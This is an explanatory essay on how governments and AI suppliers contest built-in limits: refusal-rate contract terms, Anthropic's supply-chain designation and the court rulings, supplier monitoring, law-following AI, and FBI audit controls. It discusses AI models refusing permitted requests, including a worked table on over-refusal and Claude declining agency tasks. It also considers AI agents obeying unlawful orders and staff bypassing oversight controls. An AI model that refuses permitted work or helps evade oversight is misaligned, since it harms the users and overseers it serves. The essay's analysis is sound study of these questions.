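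The Pentagon seems to have wanted a much broader relaxation. A contract document released to The Intercept describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was the Pentagon's draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. The Pentagon now also says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. The government blacked out the text under the same heading in the contract update of 27 February, so outsiders can't check what replaced it.

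Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant a model that doesn't obstruct lawful work, which is what the CDC needed. A refusal rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose an agency sends three models the same 1,000 requests, 50 of which the contract forbids:

| | Forbidden requests refused (of 50) | Permitted requests refused (of 950) | Refusal rate |
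|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 95 | 14% |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 5% |
| Model C | 2 | 3 | 0.5% |

Model A would frustrate the agency. Model B is just as strict about forbidden uses but refuses far fewer permitted requests. However, a contract requiring minimal refusals would favour Model C, which refuses almost nothing. A better contract would set separate targets for refusals of forbidden and permitted requests, and someone other than the customer would have to decide which requests are forbidden.

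### What Microsoft could not see

A supplier that hosts the product may still know little about how the customer uses it. Microsoft hosts data and AI services for Israel's defence ministry on Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company requires customers to keep controls such as human oversight.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced the result of a first review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents. They found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms or that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

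On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. EFF identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence. According to The National (2026), The Guardian alleged that the unit collected and analysed millions of calls a day. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

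In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that the investigators had examined only the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft has promised its customers privacy and does not read their content in this kind of investigation. The records contained evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

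Business records can show how much data a customer stores, but not what the data contains. Suppose a unit recorded three million calls a day, each two minutes long. Compressed speech takes up about 100 kilobytes a minute, so the recordings would add about 600 gigabytes a day. Microsoft's billing system would register that increase, but hospital scans or traffic video could produce the same figure. Investigators could recognise the pattern because The Guardian had told them what to look for. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

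On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Anthropic had no technical means of disabling Claude Gov in this way. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had discovered how its services were being used, and by then, if the reports are right, the recordings had already been in use for some time.

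Microsoft declared the inquiry complete in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the findings matched those of the previous September and that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes the company's promise of tighter human rights controls when it works with national security agencies. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, the company plans stricter checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of whether customers follow its terms, and more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. The employee channels may be the most useful of these measures, because a review that examines only business records can miss what a worried engineer has seen.

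Suppliers have a real reason to promise privacy. Hospitals and law firms would not use a cloud whose owner read their files, and an intelligence service would be even less willing. An automatic classifier is a partial compromise, because it can score content without showing it to the supplier's staff. However, someone must eventually read a flagged item to check whether the flag was right, and the customer and supplier would have to agree in advance on who that is.

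### Supplier-run and customer-run deployment compared

In a supplier-run deployment, the supplier can monitor and change the product. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon is one by its own description. Claude Gov counts as customer-run here even though other companies' clouds host it, because Anthropic has no access to it. The two kinds of deployment compare as follows on the five conditions:

| Condition | Supplier-run | Customer-run |
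|---|---|---|
| Statable | Hard for terms such as "intentionally" | Equally hard |
| Visible | The supplier can see requests if the contract allows, but few of the facts behind them | The customer has the requests and most of the facts, and the supplier has neither |
| Covered | Every request to that model passes through the supplier's filters | Only training is sure to stay with the model; the customer may control any filters |
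| Answered | The supplier can detect a breach and suspend the service, but the customer pays it | The supplier must rely on leaks, journalists or the customer's own reports |
| Protected | The customer cannot change the filters, but can press for looser ones or use another model | The customer can change the settings around the model and reject a model that refuses too much |

Visibility is the most awkward condition because neither the agency nor the supplier is well placed to meet it. The agency knows which people are citizens, where each dataset came from and whether a supervisor approved the work, but it is the party being restrained. The supplier is more independent but sees mainly text. To combine the agency's knowledge with the supplier's independence, the agency's platform could attach reliable labels to each request and the supplier's filters could check them. The director of the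 invented agency could still order staff to attach false labels, but the supplier would then have a record of the false statements.

A supplier-run deployment better protects the controls from changes, but only while the customer needs that supplier. The Pentagon also made agreements with Google and xAI to use their models on classified networks. The documents The Intercept has received about those two companies contain no section on system oversight, though the government had not yet released their contracts for the classified networks. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a request, Pentagon staff might be able to send it to another company's model.

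## Whether a government customer can refuse built-in limits

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop accepting limits of this kind from AI suppliers. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), issued a memorandum requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" provision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one subsection was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

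A supplier that accepts this provision can no longer forbid something the law permits. In principle, it could still build a control that blocks only unlawful uses, but the customer's own lawyers decide from day to day which uses are lawful. The IRS and ICE treated their address-sharing procedure as lawful until judges stopped it. A supplier bound by an "any lawful use" term would have had little ground to object before then.

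### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon had already made the same demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Other AI developers accepted the demand, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

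The Pentagon was already familiar with the two bans. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses within three days, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

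Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, although Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

### Two labels under two statutes

Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two laws that let officials keep risky suppliers out of government computer systems. Lawfare reported that no court had interpreted either law and that no American company was known to have been labelled under them. Their definitions of a supply-chain risk look alike but differ in a few important words:

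| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing | A 2018 law covering federal agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
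| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the official must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, which is retaliation the First Amendment forbids. The government's conduct undermined its stated fear of sabotage. It had threatened to declare Claude essential, and on 4 March, the day after the determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Anthropic's newer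 Mythos model for sensitive work.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law with attacks on military networks in mind, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The record did not describe any less intrusive measures that officials had considered.

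Under the judgment, the Pentagon can still refuse a supplier's built-in limits by buying elsewhere. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Lin ruled only that the Pentagon may not punish the supplier for its public criticism, or use a law against saboteurs to do so.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" and "deny"

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reading of the statute matters to anyone who builds controls into a product for the government.

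Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority found nothing in the text that limited it to them. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so under these definitions it "manipulates" the product's design to "deny" some functions, which is a risk the law covers. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

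Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch Claude off once the Pentagon was running it. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models that are "trapped in amber". That is a fair point about future models, because a department that depends on Claude would need next year's version too, and Anthropic could train it to refuse more requests.

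The court also relied on two pieces of past conduct. First, Claude's restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, probably including the CDC prompts it refused. Second, there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which Bot Mutiny reports was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about it. The second episode is weak evidence, because nobody disputed in California that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

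At the hearing in May, Katsas raised a broader worry, saying, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But that concern applies equally to the models the Pentagon kept.

On free speech, the majority considered the same events as Lin and reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that Anthropic had called for AI safeguards since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept expanding their relationship and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The timeline does suggest that the refusal triggered the label, but it explains less well why Hegseth did more than end the contract and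 told every military contractor to cut ties with the company. Lin was reviewing that wider ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

The rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the surviving label is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

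### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" out of context. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Here those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read "manipulate" as covering subversive acts carried out by deception. Henderson also cited the law's history, writing that the law was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement ...". Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the label, and so did not need to decide the free speech claim.

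The text partly supports each side. It supports the majority because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and someone can "extract data" without malice. But if "manipulate" means any skilful control over how a product works, it covers the ordinary work of every software company, and the more specific verbs add almost nothing.

The two readings would treat suppliers' controls very differently:

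| What the supplier does | Majority's reading | Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hides code that could shut the product down in a war | Covered | Covered |
| Trains a model to decline certain tasks, and tells the customer | Covered | Not covered |
| Bans a use by contract, with no technical means to stop it | Probably covered only if a later version could enforce the ban | Not covered |

On the majority's reading, a supplier runs more risk with a control that works than with a promise that nobody can enforce. The 2018 law also applies to agencies outside the Pentagon. If the supplier of the invented agency's platform locked in the check against the court's records so that the director could not remove it, the supplier would be controlling the product to disallow some searches. To exclude the supplier, the director would still have to show that national security required it and that milder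 measures were not reasonably available. The second requirement may be easy to meet, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a detailed inquiry into each use of Claude.

Few suppliers would take that risk to keep a control. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Henderson expected any company that replaced Anthropic to face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking the label.

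On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's debates described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

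### Contracts that rule out refusals

A customer can also remove a supplier's limits through ordinary contract terms, without labelling anyone. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the US government, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose and would forbid the AI to refuse work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The ban on refusals goes further than Hegseth's memorandum, because it covers the model's behaviour as well as the contract. A supplier could agree to "any lawful use" in a contract and still deliver a model that declines lawful requests, but under the draft clause each such refusal could be a breach.

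The draft's wording would be hard to apply to a trained model. If Claude declines to summarise a file, it may be following a policy that Anthropic chose, or it may have mistaken a harmless request for a dangerous one. Both kinds of refusal come from the same training, so the supplier may be unable to tell which one occurred.

Israel reportedly secured a similar protection years earlier. Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing leaked documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their standard terms. Google has said that its terms of service apply to Nimbus and that the work is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. Both could be true if the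 terms apply but Google has given up the right to suspend or restrict service when Israel breaks them.

A cloud provider's freedom to enforce limits on a government customer can depend on the wording of the contract. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions in September 2025. Google and Amazon also run their own clouds and could technically do the same, but if the reports about Nimbus are right, doing so might put them in breach of contract.

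### The agencies' argument

The agencies' case for refusing suppliers' limits can be set out in four premises:

1. Officials who answer to voters, Congress and the courts should decide which lawful operations the government carries out.
2. A supplier's executives do not answer to the public for those decisions.
3. A limit stricter than the law moves part of the decision from the officials to the executives.
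4. In a crisis, the government cannot wait for the executives to agree, or replace their product in time.

The D.C. Circuit's majority endorsed the first premise, leaving the president and the secretary of war to weigh the "competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The premise is most convincing for operations the public can see, because voters cannot punish officials for a surveillance programme they have never heard of. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the majority did here. Still, these weaknesses in officials' accountability do not make a company accountable.

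The third premise is more doubtful. The Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to terms that included Anthropic's limits, and officials could have let the arrangement end. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. A limit that the customer knows about and can decline is a condition of sale. It becomes something like a veto when the customer has no good alternative, which could happen if only two or three companies make the best models and all impose the same limit.

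In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, relies most on the fourth premise. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's bans. This episode supports Thayer's objection, because no commander would want to depend on such a call during a missile attack.

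However, if the Pentagon's main concern were a supplier's ability to interfere, its next arrangement, with OpenAI, should have worried it more than the one with Anthropic. Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, but OpenAI says it can change its filters while the military is using its models.

### The suppliers' argument

Suppliers argue that they know things about their products that customers do not. In a January 2026 email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer that knows its model sometimes misidentifies objects has good reason to say that the model must not choose targets alone, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum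 take-off weight.

The reliability argument for the ban should no longer apply once the model becomes reliable enough. The Pentagon can check this because it runs its own tests on each new Claude model. If a later model made fewer targeting errors than trained soldiers in those tests, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep the ban.

The surveillance ban depends less on reliability. Anthropic's main objection was that surveillance law has fallen behind AI, and a model that worked perfectly would make that problem worse. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which is a kind of malfunction.

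That objection is plausible, but a gap in the law doesn't show who should fill it. Even if Anthropic judges wisely where surveillance becomes excessive, a rival may not, and another supplier could use the same reasoning to stop an agency from investigating companies like itself.

A supplier has a good claim to refuse to take part, just as an engineer may decline to work on weapons. But the public cannot rely on such refusals to limit an agency, because the agency can turn to a company with fewer scruples, as the Pentagon did.

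### Putting the control in the law

A third option is for the law to require the control. The legislature would then set the limit, which answers the complaint that built-in limits give a private supplier a veto. Neither the agency nor the supplier could negotiate its removal.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make an ambitious version of this proposal, arguing that AI agents should be designed to refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. They are especially worried about government, because AI henchmen could replace the people who have always been needed to carry out unlawful orders, some of whom refuse.

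In the invented agency, the director's list needs officers to run the searches and supervisors to approve them. One of them might object, resign or call a journalist. If the director replaces them all with an AI agent that does whatever it is told, that check disappears. A law-following agent with a link to the court's records would decline to search for anyone without a removal order, and the director could not pressure it by threatening to fire it.

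The main objection is that such an agent would have to interpret contested law. The tax-address dispute shows how far this is a problem. Suppose the IRS had given ICE's 1.28 million requests to a law-following agent in the summer of 2025:

| What the agent finds | Is the law clear? | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| The address field contains "Unknown Address" | Yes, because the request must include the taxpayer's address | Refuse |
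| One employee will receive about 47,000 responses | No, because the two sides read "personally and directly engaged" differently and no court had yet ruled | Ask someone with authority to decide |
| The requests cover more than a million people at once | No, and an appeals court later found nothing in the text against disclosure on a mass scale | Ask, or go ahead |

The agent would have been useful on the first point, where the agency's own script was wrong. On the others, its answer would depend on whose reading of the law it had learned. If the supplier chose that reading in training, the supplier would again have a private veto, though a less visible one. If the agency's lawyers chose it, the agent would obey the director. The 2018 supply-chain law presents the same problem, since three experienced judges could not agree on what "manipulate" means.

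The problem would be smaller if the agent refused only what is unlawful on any reasonable reading of the law. Similarly, soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders but not every order whose legality is open to argument. The agent would then have to refer contested cases to someone outside the agency, such as a court or an inspector, and record each referral. However, a disputed programme could continue for months before anyone ruled on it, unless the statute required the agent to wait.

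A more modest statute could require the agency to use a specific control, so the model would not have to interpret anything. For example, it could bar any address search until the platform has checked the court's current records. European law already takes this approach in requiring police to log their searches. An agency could still break such a law, and a legislature could repeal it. But under a contract for "any lawful use", a search without the check would no longer be a lawful use, so a supplier that made the check impossible to skip would not be withholding anything the agency was entitled to.

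## What evidence would show that built-in controls work

A legislature that requires a control, such as a check of the court's current records before every address search, should also ask for evidence that the control works. Suppliers and agencies often say that a control "works" without making clear which of four claims they mean:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The feature exists | A demonstration on a test system |
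| It is switched on | An outsider's inspection of the live settings, repeated without notice |
| It changes what users do | A comparison with similar offices, or earlier months, that lacked it |
| It keeps the agency within the law | An outside review that covers every route to the data and includes searches that the agency's leaders ordered |

Evidence that a control exists does little to show that it is switched on, or that it changes what people do. Anduril's software had access controls, but nobody had switched them on in the Army's early prototype. A justification prompt may be on in every office while officers type "investigation" and carry on as before. A control may also change what officers do without changing what the director does.

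The fourth claim is also hard to prove, because even if the agency obeys the law, it might have done so without the control. Most public statements about these products support only the first claim. OpenAI makes the fourth kind of claim when it says it can verify its red lines, but it has published no results to support this.

### Why few recorded violations prove little

As with Minnesota's driver records and Flock's cameras, the low number of known violations that agencies often cite may mean either that officers behave well or that nobody looks hard for violations.

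UC Davis Health (2022), a Californian hospital system, says it routinely reviews who opens its patients' records. In August 2022 it determined that one employee had been opening records without a work reason since November 2017, so these violations had gone uncounted for almost five years.

A random sample is much better evidence, because whoever draws it chooses the searches without waiting for a complaint. It still leaves more room for misuse than many people expect. Suppose an inspector draws 300 searches at random from a million and finds every one of them proper. If a share p of all searches is improper, the chance of drawing 300 proper ones in a row is:

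```
(1 − p)^300

p = 0.1%   →  74%
p = 0.5%   →  22%
p = 1%     →   5%
```

A clean sample would therefore be unsurprising if one search in a thousand were improper, and would still happen about one time in twenty if one in a hundred were. Statisticians say that the sample rules out rates above about 1% "at 95% confidence". But 1% of a million searches is 10,000 improper searches. A handy approximation is that a clean sample of n searches rules out rates above 3/n:

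| Searches sampled, all proper | Highest rate not ruled out | Improper searches in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The table assumes that the inspector recognises every improper search. If the inspector misses half of them because the false reasons look plausible, each limit doubles. Sampling is also a poor way to catch individuals. If one officer ran 50 of the million searches to stalk someone, a sample of 300 would have a 1.5% chance of including any of those searches. The sample can include only searches that the system recorded.

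### The FBI's searches for Americans

The best long-run figures on built-in controls at a government agency come from the FBI. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address.

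To meet the legal test for each search, the user must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search so that it doesn't bring up much else. Software cannot judge the user's purpose or whether the search meets the rest of the test. The FBI's controls are instead meant to make users stop, explain themselves and get approval.

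They had a lot to correct. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, lists improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. FBI staff had searched the donors' names as a batch, in which one justification covers many searches.

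The counts below come from the watchdog's report and, for 2025, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2026). The last column gives the share of searches reviewed by Justice Department lawyers that failed the legal test.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Main changes to the controls | Failed the legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Users already had to give a reason, which they could pick from a menu | – |
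| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data left out by default; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; users must write their own reason | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and similar groups | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Reason required before the search runs; a lawyer approves every batch | under 1% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer approves every search for an American | 0.7% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
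| 2025 | 7,413 | – | – |

The Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~98% Query Compliance Rate* gives the 2023 figure and reports that about 2% of searches broke some rule, usually because the user mislabelled the search.

The evidence is strongest for the change of default. Until mid-2021, an FBI employee who searched several databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they opted out, and many didn't realise they were searching it. Once employees had to opt in instead, searches for Americans fell at once. The surveillance court that supervises the programme said the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for the drop.

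The total fell 86% from 2020 to 2022, which is a very large drop. The 96% fall from 2021 to 2022 exaggerates the effect because one investigation into foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 total with huge batches.

The FBI also changed how it counts. Starting with its 2022 figures, it counts each search term once, however often staff use it. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the programme, gives totals under the old method of up to 3.4 million in 2021 and about 200,000 in 2022. Both totals include repeats, so the new method doesn't explain the 94% drop between them. But comparing the old 200,000 for 2022 with the new 57,094 for 2023 makes the 2023 decline look steeper than it was.

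Neither method counts people. One American may account for ten terms, such as a passport number and several email addresses. A batch of 50 terms counts as 50 searches for Americans even if only one of the terms belongs to an American.

### Written reasons and approvals

The FBI's experience with written reasons is less tidy. In 2019 it began asking users to justify each search for an American, and let them choose a stock reason from a menu. Serious violations continued for two years, and the court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. In autumn 2021 the FBI made users write the reason themselves. (Flock went the other way in 2025, when it replaced its text box with a menu.)

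Some staff then found ways to read the results without entering a reason, because the system prompted them for one only after the search had run. The FBI closed this gap in September 2023 by moving the prompt to before the search. One employee had avoided the requirement by labelling an American as a foreigner.

The share of searches that failed the legal test fell from 9.4% to under 1% over these years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the written reasons probably helped. It did not try to measure the effect of any single reform, because the FBI had introduced so many at once, including new training, new guidance and the threat of losing access. No group of offices went without the changes, so the FBI can be compared only with its own past.

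Somewhat clearer evidence supports having lawyers approve batches of searches. Reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI required a lawyer's approval for every batch, reviewers found two batches that failed the legal test. Part of the improvement came from staff running far fewer batches.

The most thorough check covered the year after April 2024, when Congress required Justice Department lawyers to audit every search that the FBI had labelled as one for an American. They reviewed 9,089 searches, including repeats, and found that 127 broke some rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal test, 37 because of typing errors, 13 because they were too broad, and only 18 because there weren't enough facts to justify the search.

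A low rate of improper searches can still mean many of them. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from the digital rights group CDT, estimated that FBI staff ran over 8,000 improper searches in 2022, more than 20 a day, even though the rate had already improved.

The audit also depended on the FBI's own labels. If an employee marked an American's email address as foreign, the search skipped the lawyer's approval and the full audit. To look for such cases, the lawyers drew a random sample of 498 searches marked as foreign. Four broke a rule, and two of those were actually searches for Americans. By the same reasoning as for the 300 searches, this result is consistent with a true violation rate of about 0.2% to 2%.

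The controls may have stopped proper searches as well. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the watchdog that they feared staff were no longer running searches they should run, and might miss a threat. Some described "audit fatigue" or colleagues' fear of "FISA jail", meaning suspension after a mistake. None of the users the watchdog interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves. Nobody has analysed why searches fell from 57,094 to 5,518, and the totals alone don't show whether staff cut only improper searches or avoided proper ones too.

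Even so, the FBI case is better evidence for the fourth claim than anything the suppliers have published. The agency had resisted the limit. According to a 2022 court opinion that CDT quotes, FBI staff, sometimes including managers, insisted that searches were proper even after Justice Department lawyers had found violations. The FBI's reforms came after pressure from the court, Congress and two attorneys general. The improvement shows what controls can do under heavy outside pressure, and an agency without that pressure might have kept the menu.

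### The filter that nobody counted

In August 2024, four months after Congress tightened the rules, Justice Department lawyers learned of the "participants filter", a function in the FBI's main search system. A user who had opened a foreign target's messages could pick one of the target's contacts from a list and see only the messages involving that person. If the contact was American, this amounted to a search for an American. But the system treated it as a way of sorting results, so users didn't have to give a reason or get approval, and the system kept no record.

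The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, rebuilt it so that each use counted as a search, and later switched it back on. The lawyers had no records of past uses to check, but they judged that most would have met the legal test because each one only narrowed a search that was already lawful. That is reasonable, but permission to read a foreign suspect's messages doesn't always justify picking out those exchanged with one particular American.

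Just Security correctly concludes that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 and the true compliance rate are unknown. The missing data could matter a good deal. If staff had used the filter on Americans as often as they ran recorded searches (9,089 times in the year), and 10% of those uses had failed the legal test, the overall failure rate would have been 5.4% instead of 0.7%. The real numbers may be much smaller, but no audit of the recorded searches could reveal them.

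The filter was not the only tool of its kind. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year. In April the New York Times revealed that the judge had also objected to tools that agencies use to process messages (The American Prospect, 2026). The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants to require warrants for these searches, says the opinion reportedly describes a second FBI filter like the first, and similar tools at the NSA and the CIA. The Times reported that the agencies must re-engineer the tools, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

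Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, called the court's concern a "sign that the oversight system is working", as quoted in the Daily Herald. The court did find the problem, which supports his view, but only in the fifth year of reforms. In the meantime, officials used the incomplete counts to argue that the reforms had succeeded. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* highlights a 94% drop in searches between 2022 and 2025.

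The opinion remains secret. The statute lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on renewal, though *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, explains that the court's approval keeps the surveillance going until March 2027. EPIC sued for the opinion's release on 24 November. Until the opinion is released, the public can read the FBI's compliance rate without the ruling that explains what the rate leaves out.

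### Email warnings to hospital staff

Unlike the FBI figures, a hospital study has a comparison group. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, JAMA Network Open, 2022) tested whether a warning stops staff from repeating unauthorized access.

Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them a warning the same night and sent nothing to the other 225. Becker's Hospital Review's *How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees* gives the results:

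| | Employees | Opened records improperly again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned by email | 219 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Not warned | 225 | 90 | 40% |

If the email had made no difference, about 88 of the warned employees would have reoffended. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between that figure and the actual number. This is good evidence that responding promptly to a first offence changes what employees do. The response probably works by showing them that somebody reads the log.

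It is less clear how the hospital chose whom to warn. Veeva's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, says the 219 were "randomly selected", but the published title calls the trial nonrandomized. If the selection wasn't random, the two groups may have differed from the start, although the selection would have to be very lopsided to produce 4 against 90.

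Protenus, which sells the monitoring software, also had a stake in the result. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists the company as the trial's lead sponsor, and Protenus' chief executive, Nick Culbertson, is one of the three authors. The company publicized the finding in a press release, *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access*.

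The study counted only reoffending that the software detected, so an employee who appeared to stop snooping after a warning might have borrowed a colleague's login instead. It covered one hospital and only people whom the software had already caught once. The hospital also wanted the snooping to stop, whereas officers working through the director's list would get the warning email from the same office that gave them the list.

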